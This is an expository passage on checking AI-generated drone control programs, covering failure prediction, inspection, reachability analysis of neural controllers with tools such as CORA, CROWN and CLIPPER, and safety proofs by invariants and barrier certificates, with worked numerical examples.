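Other researchers found stronger warning signs. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) trained simple predictors on earlier runs of a task and scored up to 0.95 on new runs of the same task. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model's confidence in its first few steps of a household task predicted the outcome with a within-task AUROC of 0.68. That model succeeded only about 20% of the time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found clearer signals in weaker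 agents, so differences in agent strength may explain part of the disagreement. Some runs probably show early signs of failure, but a high overall score is poor evidence that a predictor has found them.

If a drone company knows that deliveries in a gale often fail, it has a reason to keep its drones on the ground in one. To decide whether to abort a flight already in progress, the company needs to know whether that particular flight is going wrong, and aborting has its own risks. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study in which a good failure predictor made an agent less successful, because the interventions disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

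Even a real AUROC of 0.84 would be a weak safeguard on its own. If the risk scores of good and bad flights followed two bell curves of equal width, the company would have to cancel about 59% of the good flights to catch 95% of the bad ones.

### Predicting at short range

The lower scores on unfamiliar benchmarks may suggest that prediction is hopeless for an open-ended system. But since the novelty condition describes an observer who has stopped learning, it allows good short-range predictions by one who has not. Suppose the expected loss on output T, for an observer who has seen the first t outputs, is

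ℓ(t, T) = log₂(1 + T − t) bits.

This satisfies both conditions for open-endedness, because the loss rises with T and falls with t. An observer who stops learning has a loss of 10 bits on the output 1,023 places later, and her loss on later outputs grows without limit. An observer who updates after every output never has a loss of more than 1 bit on the next one.

The drone company could therefore retrain its predictor every evening on the newest programs in the archive. The definition of open-endedness doesn't guarantee that short-range prediction works for this search, so the company would have to test whether it does. Retraining also requires results from the new programs. The simulator supplies these within hours, but real collisions will hopefully be too rare to improve the predictor much.

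### When a safety argument needs this kind of prediction

A worker who unloads parcels beside a landing drone needs to know where it will move in the next few seconds. She can't work out which way to step from a speed limit of 12 metres per second or a collision rate of 1 in 1,000. The company could fence off the landing area so that she no longer needs the prediction. It could also give every drone the same fixed landing routine and let the search vary only the rest of the flight. She could then predict the movements that matter to her without knowing anything about the new program.

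Irreversible actions are another case. Suppose a company's damaged drone is over a street and can cut its motors and open a parachute, once. A failure rate averaged over thousands of landings helps the company choose a parachute. But the decision to open it now depends on the current wind and the people below, and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. Barkan and colleagues make the general point that where failure has serious consequences, one has to know when not to act. The company needs a good estimate of the harm from this one landing, though it doesn't need to predict the parachute's exact path.

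### Inspection in place of prediction

Instead of predicting an output, the company can often wait until it exists and check it before use. The second predictor then estimates p̂(V | i, o, s, u), where o is the finished output. Adding o can't make the best available prediction worse, because a predictor can ignore it, and it usually helps a great deal. Once the day's program exists, an engineer can read it, run it on a year of recorded sensor data and fly it in simulated storms.

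She has to inspect the same program that the drones will run. If the company saved only the prompt and had the language model write the program again for each drone, the drones might receive versions that she never saw, even at temperature zero. The company should store the file she approved and load exact copies of it onto the drones.

Inspection also depends on the inspector's judgement. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites research in which human ratings of a question's difficulty predicted language models' errors well, but people used difficulty poorly when trying to spot those errors. Some outputs can also do harm before anyone approves them. For example, a person who inspects a dangerous chemical recipe has already received it.

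Above all, inspection takes time. If checking an output takes longer than the situation allows, the company must either use the output unchecked or not use it at all. Only an automatic check is fast enough to examine each of a drone's commands before the drone executes it. When even that would be too slow, the drone needs a default action that the company has examined beforehand. Waiting may not be a safe default, because a drone that hovers while someone on the ground considers its next move uses up the battery it needs to land.

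## Computing the set of states a learned controller can reach

When a drone can't wait for each command to be checked, the company can try to prove before take-off that the commands will never lead to an accident. The usual method is *reachability analysis*. A simulation follows one flight from one starting position, whereas reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the drone could reach from any allowed starting position. If the set contains no unsafe state, the engineer has proved a bound on all the flights without predicting any of them.

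Suppose the company's search has begun to write control programs that contain a small neural network. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function, often ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Although this is all ordinary arithmetic, an engineer can't read a braking threshold from the weights the way she could from the 59-line landing program.

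### From starting states to a verdict

For a program in flight, the state x is a list of numbers such as the drone's position and velocity. Each command changes the state that the controller reads next, which closes a loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one turn of this loop as

x′ = x + δ(F(x) + B u(x) + ε), with ε ∈ E.

Here u(x) is the controller's command, and B determines which parts of the state it changes directly. F(x) is the rate at which the state would change without the command, ε is a disturbance such as a gust of wind, E is the set of disturbances the engineer allows for, and δ is the length of the time step. The analysis then goes as follows:

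1. Choose the set X₀ of allowed starting states.
2. Work out which commands the controller can issue for states in X₀.
3. Apply the dynamics to every state, together with its command and every allowed disturbance. The result, X₁, is the *one-step image* of X₀.
4. Repeat this to get X₂, X₃ and so on, up to the *horizon* T, the last step that the proof has to cover.
5. Check that none of these sets overlaps the set A of unsafe states. If the drone also has to arrive somewhere, check that one of them lies entirely inside the goal set G.

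Steps 2 and 3 are the hard ones. On a region of states where no ReLU neuron switches between "on" and "off", the network is a linear function, which is easy to analyse. But a network with 100 such neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on–off patterns, about 10³⁰. Most never occur for a given starting set, but the number that do can multiply with every step. This kind of verification is NP-complete even for a network without the loop, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

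*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) builds sets from polynomials and shows that no such set, of any degree, exactly matches the curve of a sigmoid (a smooth, S-shaped function common in neural networks) over an interval.

Verification tools therefore compute a sound over-approximation X̂ₜ, a simpler set that contains all of Xₜ. Containment follows by induction. X̂₀ contains X₀, and if X̂ₜ contains Xₜ, then X̂ₜ₊₁ contains Xₜ₊₁, because the tool makes X̂ₜ₊₁ large enough to hold every state reachable from X̂ₜ in one step.

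If X̂ₜ doesn't overlap the unsafe set, neither does Xₜ, and the system is safe at step t. If X̂ₜ does overlap it, the overlap may consist entirely of states that no flight ever reaches, so the verdict is "unknown". Proving that the system is unsafe requires finding a flight that ends in an unsafe state. The tool CORA, for example, first simulates random flights. When one of them breaks the specification, CORA checks it again with reachability analysis, because an ordinary simulation is not a proof.

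### A box that grows while the true set shrinks

A very small example shows how an over-approximation can go wrong. Let x be a drone's sideways distance in metres from the line it should follow between two walls, which stand 2 metres away on either side. Every half second, a network with two neurons issues a sideways velocity, so that

x′ = x + 0.5u, where u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the first term is −x and the second is 0, and when x is negative, these values are swapped. So u is always −x, and x′ is always 0.5x. A drone that starts within 1 metre of the line is within 0.5 metres after one step and about 0.03 metres after five.

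The simplest way to compute with sets is interval arithmetic, which stores only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. For x in [−1, 1], both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) lie in [0, 1]. So u lies in [−1, 1], 0.5u lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and x′ lies in [−1.5, 1.5]. The interval grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step. After two steps it is ±2.25 metres and overlaps the walls, and after five it is about ±7.6 metres. The analysis therefore returns "unknown", even though the controller brings the drone closer to the line at every step.

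The upper limit of 1.5 would require a drone at x = 1 to receive the command u = 1, but the controller issues that command only at x = −1. Interval arithmetic treats the position and the command as independent. Engineers call this the *dependency problem*. It appears whenever the same quantity enters a calculation more than once, as the state of a controlled system always does.

One remedy is to split the starting set. On [0, 1], the second neuron is off, u lies in [−1, 0], and x′ lies in [−0.5, 1]. On [−1, 0], x′ lies in [−1, 0.5]. The union of these two ranges is [−1, 1], so the computed set no longer grows, but it doesn't shrink either. With 200 equal pieces, the computed range is [−0.505, 0.505], very close to the true one. This drone has only one state variable, but cutting each of 12 variables into 200 pieces would produce about 4 × 10²⁷ boxes, a problem known as the *curse of dimensionality*.

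### Carrying lines instead of intervals

The other remedy is to keep track of how each quantity depends on x. On [0, 1], the tool can record that u = −x, rather than only that u lies in [−1, 0]. It then computes x′ = x − 0.5x = 0.5x, which lies in [0, 0.5]. The other half, [−1, 0], gives [−0.5, 0], and together the two halves give exactly [−0.5, 0.5].

This works perfectly because neither neuron switches inside either half. For a neuron that may switch, a tool can trap its output between two straight lines. According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, if the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and r > 0, then

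αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ r(z − l)/(r − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. When z lies in [−1, 1], the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. To find the largest possible x′ in the example without splitting, use the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign, and the upper line for ReLU(−x):

x′ ≤ x − 0.5αx + 0.5(−0.5x + 0.5) = (0.75 − 0.5α)x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is at most 1 with α = 0 and at most 0.5, the true maximum, with α = 1. Both slopes give valid bounds, but only α = 1 gives a useful one here. The lower limit follows in the same way.

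| Method | After one step | After five steps |
|---|---|---|
| True set | ±0.5 m | ±0.03 m |
| Intervals | ±1.5 m | ±7.6 m |
| Intervals, split at zero | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| Linear bounds with α = 0, no split | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| Linear bounds with α = 1, no split | ±0.5 m | ±0.03 m |
| Linear expressions, split at zero | ±0.5 m | ±0.03 m |

This technique is called *linear bound propagation*, and CROWN is a widely used version of it. In a larger network, CROWN works back from the output one layer at a time, replacing each neuron with its two lines, until it has a linear bound in terms of the network's input. Li and colleagues compare the amount of computation to that of one backward pass in ordinary training. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes automatically to make the bound as tight as it can.

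When the bound is still too loose, tools use *branch-and-bound*. They split the problem into two parts, either by dividing the range of an input or by considering separately the cases where a particular neuron is on and off. They compute a bound for each part, set aside any part they can prove safe, and split the rest again. They stop when no parts remain, when they find a real counterexample, or when they run out of time.

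The choice of split matters because cutting every variable equally would soon produce too many parts. One rule that Li and colleagues describe multiplies the width of each input's range by the size of its coefficient in the current linear bound, and cuts the input with the largest product. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

### Sets that turn and bend

If the tool stores the result of each step as a box, it can greatly overestimate the set of reachable states after many steps, even if it calculates each step perfectly. Suppose the state has two coordinates and each step turns it by 45 degrees about the origin, as happens with the position and velocity of a swinging weight in suitable units. A square centred on the origin that extends 1 unit in each direction turns into a diamond with corners 1.41 units away. The smallest upright box around the diamond also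 extends 1.41 units in each direction. If the tool keeps only this box, the next step turns the whole box, and the new box around it extends 2 units. After eight steps, the true set is the original square again, but the box is 16 times as wide.

Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*. To avoid it, a tool needs sets that can turn. A *zonotope* is a set of the form

{c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : every βⱼ ∈ [−1, 1]},

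where c is the centre and each g is an arrow that stretches the set in one direction. The square has two arrows, (1, 0) and (0, 1). To turn a zonotope, the tool turns its centre and arrows, and the result is exact. Zonotopes also help with the dependency problem, because the same β can appear in both the position and the command, and cancel when the tool adds them.

The dynamics of a real vehicle also bend sets. When a car moves at speed v in direction θ, its position coordinates change at rates v cos θ and v sin θ, so a range of directions produces an arc. A *Taylor model* describes such a curve with a polynomial and an interval guaranteed to contain the error. For example, θ − θ³/6 approximates sin θ with an error of at most 0.00026 when θ is between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. A *polynomial zonotope* allows products such as β₁²β₂ in place of single βs, so its edges can also curve.

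Taylor models work best on narrow sets, because their polynomial matches the function at a single point. Xie and Alanwar show how inaccurate they can be on wide ones, using the function 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1]. Its Taylor series is 1 − 25x² + 625x⁴ − …, whose terms grow without limit when x is more than 0.2 from zero. With a polynomial of degree 10, the Taylor enclosure was about 30 million times as wide as the function's true range, and a higher degree would have made it worse. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, which fits the function over the whole interval, gave an enclosure only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. In some of their tests on controlled systems, changing only the polynomial from Taylor to Chebyshev produced a proof where the result had been "unknown".

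### What the tools could prove in 2026

Each year, researchers who build these tools run them on a shared set of problems in a "friendly competition" called ARCH-COMP. The 2026 results for neural controllers are in a report by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. Four tools took part, on 12 benchmarks. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the network and the dynamics. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN with Taylor models, JuliaReach combines zonotopes with Taylor models, and immrax combines CROWN with intervals and other flat-sided sets. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. The results on six problems give a fair picture:

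| Task | State variables | Hidden neurons | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Drive a simple car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved it, in 7 to 11 seconds |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle (controller trained for robustness) | 4 | 128 | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
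| Bring a quadrotor to a height of about 1 metre | 12 | 192 | 50 | CORA proved it in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach returned "unknown" |
| Keep an aircraft's position and angles within limits | 12 | 220 | 20 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach found a real violation |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 | CORA and JuliaReach returned "unknown" |

The quadrotor is the closest to a delivery drone. Its controller had to work from any starting position within 0.4 metres of the origin and any starting velocity up to 0.4 metres per second in each direction. CROWN-Reach split this starting set into 1,024 boxes to complete its proof. JuliaReach could prove the result only for starting ranges a hundred times narrower, although its simulations suggested that the controller worked across the full set.

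Together, the tools proved or refuted every tested variant of ten benchmarks. Sasaki and colleagues list the remaining results as "unknown" and report no time-outs. The spacecraft problem stayed unsolved for another year. CORA's simulated flights looked stable, but its computed set "explodes over time", much like the box between the two walls. The other difficult case was a cart that must balance a pole. Its controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so errors can build up over 500 steps. CORA completed a proof only after each of the four starting variables was limited to 40% of its original range, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

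A controller's training can affect how hard it is to verify as much as its size can. For the robot and its obstacle, the organisers supplied two networks with the same number of neurons, one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other trained on whole sets of states at a time to make it less sensitive to small differences. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. If the drone company plans to verify its programs, it could add ease of verification to the score that guides the search.

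The tools gave essentially the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025, on the same benchmarks and hardware. The main improvement was speed. For example, JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum problem fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### CLIPPER and FABRIC

*Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, introduced CLIPPER, a newer method that applies branch-and-bound to the network and the dynamics together. CLIPPER usually stores a box around the reachable states after each step. Where the box is too loose, it carries linear bounds across several steps, so the calculation still includes how later states depend on the starting state.

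The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 state variables, 50 to 512 hidden neurons and 10 to 50 steps. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications. The other four specifications were false, and the researchers count those problems as solved because CLIPPER computed a set for each, which brings the total to 10 of 12. CORA solved eight by the same count, and CLIPPER solved every problem that any other tool did. CORA was faster on the problems where the set of states turns as the vehicle steers. The researchers think this is probably due to the wrapping effect, since CLIPPER reports boxes and CORA uses zonotopes.

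CLIPPER never split a neuron in these tests, because with such small controllers most of the error came from bounding the physical dynamics, not the network. In the 500-neuron car controller, only seven neurons could switch during the first pass.

These results are not directly comparable with those of the 2026 competition because CLIPPER's tests replaced continuous motion with discrete time steps. No tool could then prove the quadrotor result that CORA and CROWN-Reach had proved for continuous motion. A pendulum controller that three tools verified in the competition violates its specification in the discrete version, and also in immrax's version, where the controller responds continuously instead of 20 times a second. A proof therefore applies only to a particular model of the dynamics, which may differ from the real aircraft.

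Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute forward from the starting states for most of the horizon and backward from the unsafe states for the last few steps. The example with the two walls shows why this can help. To hit a wall 2 metres from the line on the next step, the drone would have to be at least 4 metres from the line now, and to hit it in two steps, at least 8 metres. So no drone between the walls can hit one later. Plain intervals put the drone within 1.5 metres of the line after one step, which completes the proof, even though the same intervals overlap the walls if the engineer runs them forward one more step.

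When the tool works backward from unsafe states, it needs an over-approximation that includes every state that *may* lead to danger. Working backward from a goal instead requires an under-approximation, which contains only states that *must* lead to the goal. If the forward set lies entirely inside this under-approximation, every flight reaches the goal.

The FABRIC tests used systems with four or six state variables and horizons of 10 to 50 steps. The networks ranged from three layers of 32 neurons to three layers of 200, or one layer of 1,000. With the largest car controller, forward analysis took 2,928 seconds to check in a single run that the car reaches its goal and avoids the unsafe states. FABRIC proved the two properties separately in 385 and 409 seconds, about 790 in total. On an easy problem with an actuated cart, FABRIC was slower than forward analysis because its backward analysis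 took more time than it saved. With the largest controller for a rotating aircraft, FABRIC took about twice as long as forward analysis to prove both properties.

### How far this is from a large model

The quadrotor controller has about 9,300 weights, while GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 19 million times as many. Researchers can analyse larger networks when they leave out the feedback loop, for example to show that small changes to an image won't change a classifier's answer. But none of these results comes close to proving what a large language model will do over a long series of actions.

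Size is one of several obstacles to computing the reachable states of a language model that acts for a user. The quadrotor's state is 12 numbers, and its motion follows known equations. The language model's "state" includes a long text, the contents of other computers and the reactions of people. Nobody has equations for how all of these change, or a description of the unsafe states as precise as "more than 2 metres from the line", and a faster verification tool would not provide either.

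The difficulty grows quickly when a controller works from camera images. Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on an emergency braking system whose network takes images as input. The state has only two variables, the distance to an obstacle and the car's speed, and the equations of motion are linear. Other researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these and left 2,752 undecided, even though the image experiments took 120 hours on a powerful graphics processor.

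The drone company's proof has to cover only the control program that flies the drone, not the language model that wrote it. If that program contains a network of a few hundred neurons, the company may be able to verify it, even if the language model is large and unpredictable.

However, each of these proofs covers one fixed controller, from one set of starting states, up to one horizon. A proof for five seconds doesn't cover the sixth, so an engineer who wants a guarantee for an unlimited time needs an invariant. If the search changes a single weight, the proof no longer applies, even if the new program flies almost identically. The company would need a new proof every evening for the program it is about to load. At the speeds in the table, that could take half a minute or an hour, which is practical for one program a day but perhaps not for every candidate in the search. On some evenings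 the result will be "unknown", and the company will have to keep flying the previous program, even though the new one may be better and safe.

A few proofs remain valid when the controller changes, because they don't use its weights. Part of CLIPPER's progress on the braking system came from such a proof. The system limits the network's output to a range between no braking and full braking, and drag slows the car even without the brakes. If the car would coast to a stop from a given state before reaching the obstacle, that state is safe whatever the network does. The calculation takes microseconds, and its result would still hold for a new network with the same output limits.

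## Proving that every step preserves a property

Reachability analysis stops at a horizon, whereas an invariant covers flights of any length. Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019), in *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, state the rule for proving safety with an invariant as three conditions. Here I is the property, S₀ the set of starting states, T(s, s′) a possible step and A the set of unsafe states:

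1. The property holds at the start: s ∈ S₀ ⇒ I(s).
2. Each step preserves it: I(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′).
3. It excludes every unsafe state: I(s) ⇒ s ∉ A.

The first two conditions make I an invariant. The third makes it useful in a safety argument. Many properties, such as "the drone has a position", hold after every step but don't help show that the system is safe.

### A drone in front of a wall

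Suppose a drone is flying straight at a wall. It is d metres away, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by at most a = 5 m/s². For now, assume it always brakes as hard as it can. The unsafe states are those with d < 0, where the drone would be inside the wall.

The obvious candidate for an invariant, d ≥ 0, excludes the unsafe states but fails the second condition. A drone 0.1 metres from the wall and flying towards it at 10 metres per second satisfies d ≥ 0, but hits the wall about a hundredth of a second later. Perhaps no real flight reaches that state, but the proof still fails because d ≥ 0 doesn't limit speed and so allows the state.

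A better candidate includes the stopping distance, v²/(2a). Let

h = d − v²/(2a),

which is the distance that would remain after a full stop. Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v and v changes at the rate −a. Writing ḣ for the rate of change of h,

ḣ = −v − (v/a)(−a) = −v + v = 0.

So h stays constant until the drone stops, and if h ≥ 0 at the start, it stays nonnegative. Because v²/(2a) is never negative, h ≥ 0 implies d ≥ 0. If every allowed start has h ≥ 0, all three conditions hold. The invariant allows speeds up to 10 metres per second at 10 metres from the wall, but only 1 metre per second at 0.1 metres.

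A real drone brakes only when it needs to, and its program makes a new decision every r seconds. In the worst case, the drone accelerates at its maximum rate b until the next decision and only then starts to brake. It therefore needs a distance of

rv + br²/2 + (v + br)²/(2a).

With r = 0.1 s, b = 5 m/s² and v = 10 m/s, this comes to 12.05 m. If the wall is farther away, the program may issue any command; otherwise it must brake fully. Either way, h ≥ 0 still holds at the next decision. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) gives an equivalent formula with an extra term for moving obstacles. If the obstacle can approach at 2 m/s, the drone needs another 4.4 m.

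*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies the same idea to traffic. Its invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would still come to rest behind it if the front car braked as hard as possible while the rear car braked only as hard as the rules require.

### The strongest and the weakest invariant

An invariant contains every state the system can reach, however long it runs. The exact set of reachable states is itself an invariant, since it contains the starting states and no step leads out of it. It is the strongest invariant because every other one contains it. So if a system is safe, there is always an invariant that proves it, at least as a set of states. But Feldman and colleagues point out that every such invariant may be too long to write down.

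The other extreme is the set of all states from which the drone can still avoid a crash. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) describes how to compute this set up to a fixed time horizon. The method works backward from the failures to find every state from which no commands can prevent a failure under the worst disturbance. The remaining states are exactly those from which some controller can keep the system safe. For the drone and the wall, with no time limit, the set is all states with h ≥ 0, because a drone with h < 0 will crash even under full braking.

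An engineer can use any invariant between these extremes, and a larger one is often easier to handle. If the company's drones always start 50 metres from the wall and rarely exceed 3 metres per second, they reach only a small part of the region h ≥ 0. The exact shape of that part depends on every line of the control program, whereas h depends only on the brakes.

### Barrier certificates and control barrier functions

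When the state has many variables, engineers often describe an invariant with a single function of the state. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that is at most 0 at every allowed starting state, is greater than 0 at every unsafe state, and never increases from one step to the next. The system therefore can't get from a state with B ≤ 0 to one with B > 0.

Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, include an example small enough to check by hand. When simplified, its equations are

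x′ = −0.01y and y′ = 0.01x.

At the start, x is between 0.1 and 0.4 and y is between 0.1 and 0.55. The unsafe states have x between 0.45 and 0.5 and y between 0.6 and 1. The certificate is B = x² + y² − 0.5, which is at most −0.0375 at the start and at least 0.0625 in the unsafe states. Each step multiplies x² + y² by 0.0001, so B never increases and the system never reaches an unsafe state, however many steps it takes.

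For the braking drone, B = −h is a barrier certificate. In normal flight, however, the requirement that B never increase is much too strict. When a drone cruises towards the wall at 8 metres per second, h falls by 8 metres every second, which is harmless when the wall is 100 metres away. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces a weaker requirement to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. For smooth motion, it is enough that h does not decrease at the boundary, where h = 0.

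A *control barrier function* extends this requirement to the interior of the safe region. In every state x there, the system must have at least one available command u for which

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If α(h) = h, with h in metres and time in seconds, h can fall at up to 16 metres per second when it is 16 metres, but it cannot fall when it is zero. So h never falls below h(0)e⁻ᵗ, which is positive if h(0) is positive.

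If u is the drone's deceleration, then ḣ = −v + vu/a, and the inequality becomes u ≥ a(1 − h/v). At 8 metres per second, this gives:

| Distance to the wall | h | Commands that satisfy the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 22.4 m | 16 m | Accelerate at up to 5 m/s², hold speed or brake |
| 14.4 m | 8 m | Hold speed or brake |
| 10 m | 3.6 m | Brake at 2.75 m/s² or more |
| 6.4 m | 0 m | Brake at the full 5 m/s² |

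Far from the wall, the program can choose its commands for any reason without changing the proof that h ≥ 0, which needs only the fact that each command satisfies the inequality. This is a major advantage for a company whose programs change every evening, because the reachability proofs for neural controllers depended on every weight in the network. The company still has to ensure that every command satisfies the inequality, either by proving it for each new program or by placing a filter between the program and the motors.

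In *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) proved results of this kind with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving machines. When their model robot has enough room to stop, it may pick any acceleration within its physical limits; otherwise, it must brake. One proof therefore applies to a family of controllers, and a faster algorithm does not necessarily require a new proof. The researchers also warn that a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic. If rain reduces the drone's braking to 4 m/s², the proof for 5 m/s² remains correct, but the drone may hit the wall.

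Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, proved properties of a simplified model of the steering and speed controller in Autoware, an open-source driving system, then monitored the actual software in simulated drives to check whether it met the model's assumptions. The software reached its target points to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 metres per second, so any claim about the real controller needs at least that much tolerance.

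Ames and colleagues describe a general way to construct h. The engineer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking, and defines h as the smallest distance to danger during that manoeuvre. For a drone at distance d and speed v, that distance is d − v²/(2a), the same h as before. They add that if noise pushes the system slightly outside the safe region, a controller that obeys the inequality everywhere brings it back. This drone could not do that, because the inequality would require more than 5 m/s² of braking. The company could keep some braking in reserve by using a = 4 in the formula, which adds 1.6 metres to the required stopping distance at 8 metres per second.

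### Learned certificates

Few aircraft have a stopping distance as simple as v²/(2a). For more complicated dynamics, researchers train a neural network to serve as the barrier function. They sample many states, penalise the network wherever it violates the conditions, and adjust its weights until the violations disappear. But a network that satisfies the conditions at every sampled state may still violate them between those states, so a separate tool has to check the whole region. If the tool finds a violation, the researchers can add that state to the training data and retrain the network.

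This check considers only one step, or one instant, at a time, so approximation errors don't build up over a long flight as they do in reachability analysis. But it has to cover the whole region that the certificate describes, including parts that no flight visits.

In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) call this check the main bottleneck. Earlier tools gave the exact nonlinear conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for numbers satisfying a logical formula. Vertovec and colleagues instead bounded the network above and below with linear functions, as CROWN does. Because the barrier condition depends on how fast the function changes, they also had to bound the network's slopes. They divided the state space into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and split any piece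 where the bounds were too loose.

On two networks with two layers of 64 neurons, the method took 1.66 and 5.83 seconds, while the SMT solver dReal took 635 and 1,820. The method verified a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds, but dReal ran out of time on it. Another network with two layers of 64 neurons took the method 2,147 seconds and required more than three million pieces, so size was not the only source of difficulty.

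Much larger systems can be certified as safe if they have a helpful structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) studies *monotone* systems, in which raising some of the state variables now never lowers any of them later. In its motorway model, for example, more cars on any stretch now never means fewer cars anywhere later. The method also requires that an unsafe state stay unsafe when any of its variables are raised, as a congested motorway stays congested when cars are added.

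They train a barrier function B that is monotone too, and divide the states into boxes. Let p be the lowest corner of a box, q its highest corner, f the step, and δ the threshold that B must not cross. For each box, they check that

B(p) ≤ δ ⇒ B(f(q)) ≤ δ.

Checking the lower corner p and the upper corner q is enough to cover every state in the box. If any state x in the box has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(p) ≤ δ, because p is no higher than x. The check then gives B(f(q)) ≤ δ, and since x is no higher than q, B(f(x)) ≤ δ. The method requires a simulator of the system but not its equations.

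Alavi and colleagues used it to certify a motorway model with 1,000 variables in 542 seconds and a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in 787 seconds. The second result required only 13,666 simulator samples. The two earlier methods they tried on these systems either failed to converge within 12 hours or ran out of memory.

A drone that brakes near walls is not monotone in its speed and closeness to the wall. If two drones are flying at the same speed, the one closer to the wall brakes first and soon becomes slower than the other. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their record sizes are for systems that were already monotone.

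### Why finding an invariant is usually harder than checking one

Checking that braking preserves h ≥ 0 took one line of calculus, but thinking of the stopping distance was harder. Feldman and colleagues report that people in the field call finding the invariant the "Eureka!" step. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) notes that KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, helps to prove invariants but that people still need ingenuity to identify them.

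A simplified version of an example from Feldman and colleagues shows why mechanical search can fail. A 64-bit counter starts at zero, each step adds an even number, and the program crashes if all 64 bits are ever 1. The property "not all bits are 1" is true but not inductive, because the value two below the forbidden one satisfies it, yet adding 2 causes a crash. An algorithm could exclude that value too, then the next one that leads to it, and so on through all 2⁶³ odd numbers, about nine quintillion. It could instead use the property "the counter is even", which is inductive and rules out a crash because the forbidden value is odd.

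Practical algorithms therefore generalise from each counterexample and exclude many states at once. They must exclude enough states to finish, without ruling out any that the system really reaches. For example, from the drone 0.1 metres away at 10 metres per second, an algorithm might wrongly exclude all speeds above 5 metres per second, at any distance.

For systems with finitely many yes-or-no variables, checking a proposed invariant amounts to a few questions of the form "Does any state violate this?", which modern solvers often answer quickly. Finding one means asking whether an invariant exists that no state violates. Feldman and colleagues prove that this problem, for invariants of limited length, is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ. Researchers believe that such problems remain hard even for a computer that gets instant answers to all the simpler questions. Feldman and colleagues also prove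 that any algorithm that learns about the system only by asking what one step can do needs exponentially many questions in the worst case. This holds however much computing power the algorithm has and doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. For general programs, *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) notes that the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve every case.

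Finding an invariant is not always harder than checking it. If the invariant is a combination of properties from a fixed list, the Houdini algorithm can start with the whole list and repeatedly discard properties that fail until every step preserves the remaining ones together. Training a neural certificate may also take less time than checking it.

Sometimes the engineer can use *k-induction* instead of finding a cleverer property. K-induction assumes that the property held for the last K steps, instead of only the last one. Suppose the drone never exceeds 12 metres per second and brakes fully throughout. After 2.4 seconds it must have stopped, so if d ≥ 0 held for all of that time, it will continue to hold. The engineer then has to check the first 2.4 seconds separately. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program-verification tool, properties that k-induction can't prove on its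 own need an auxiliary invariant, and finding one is the main bottleneck for programs with complex loops.

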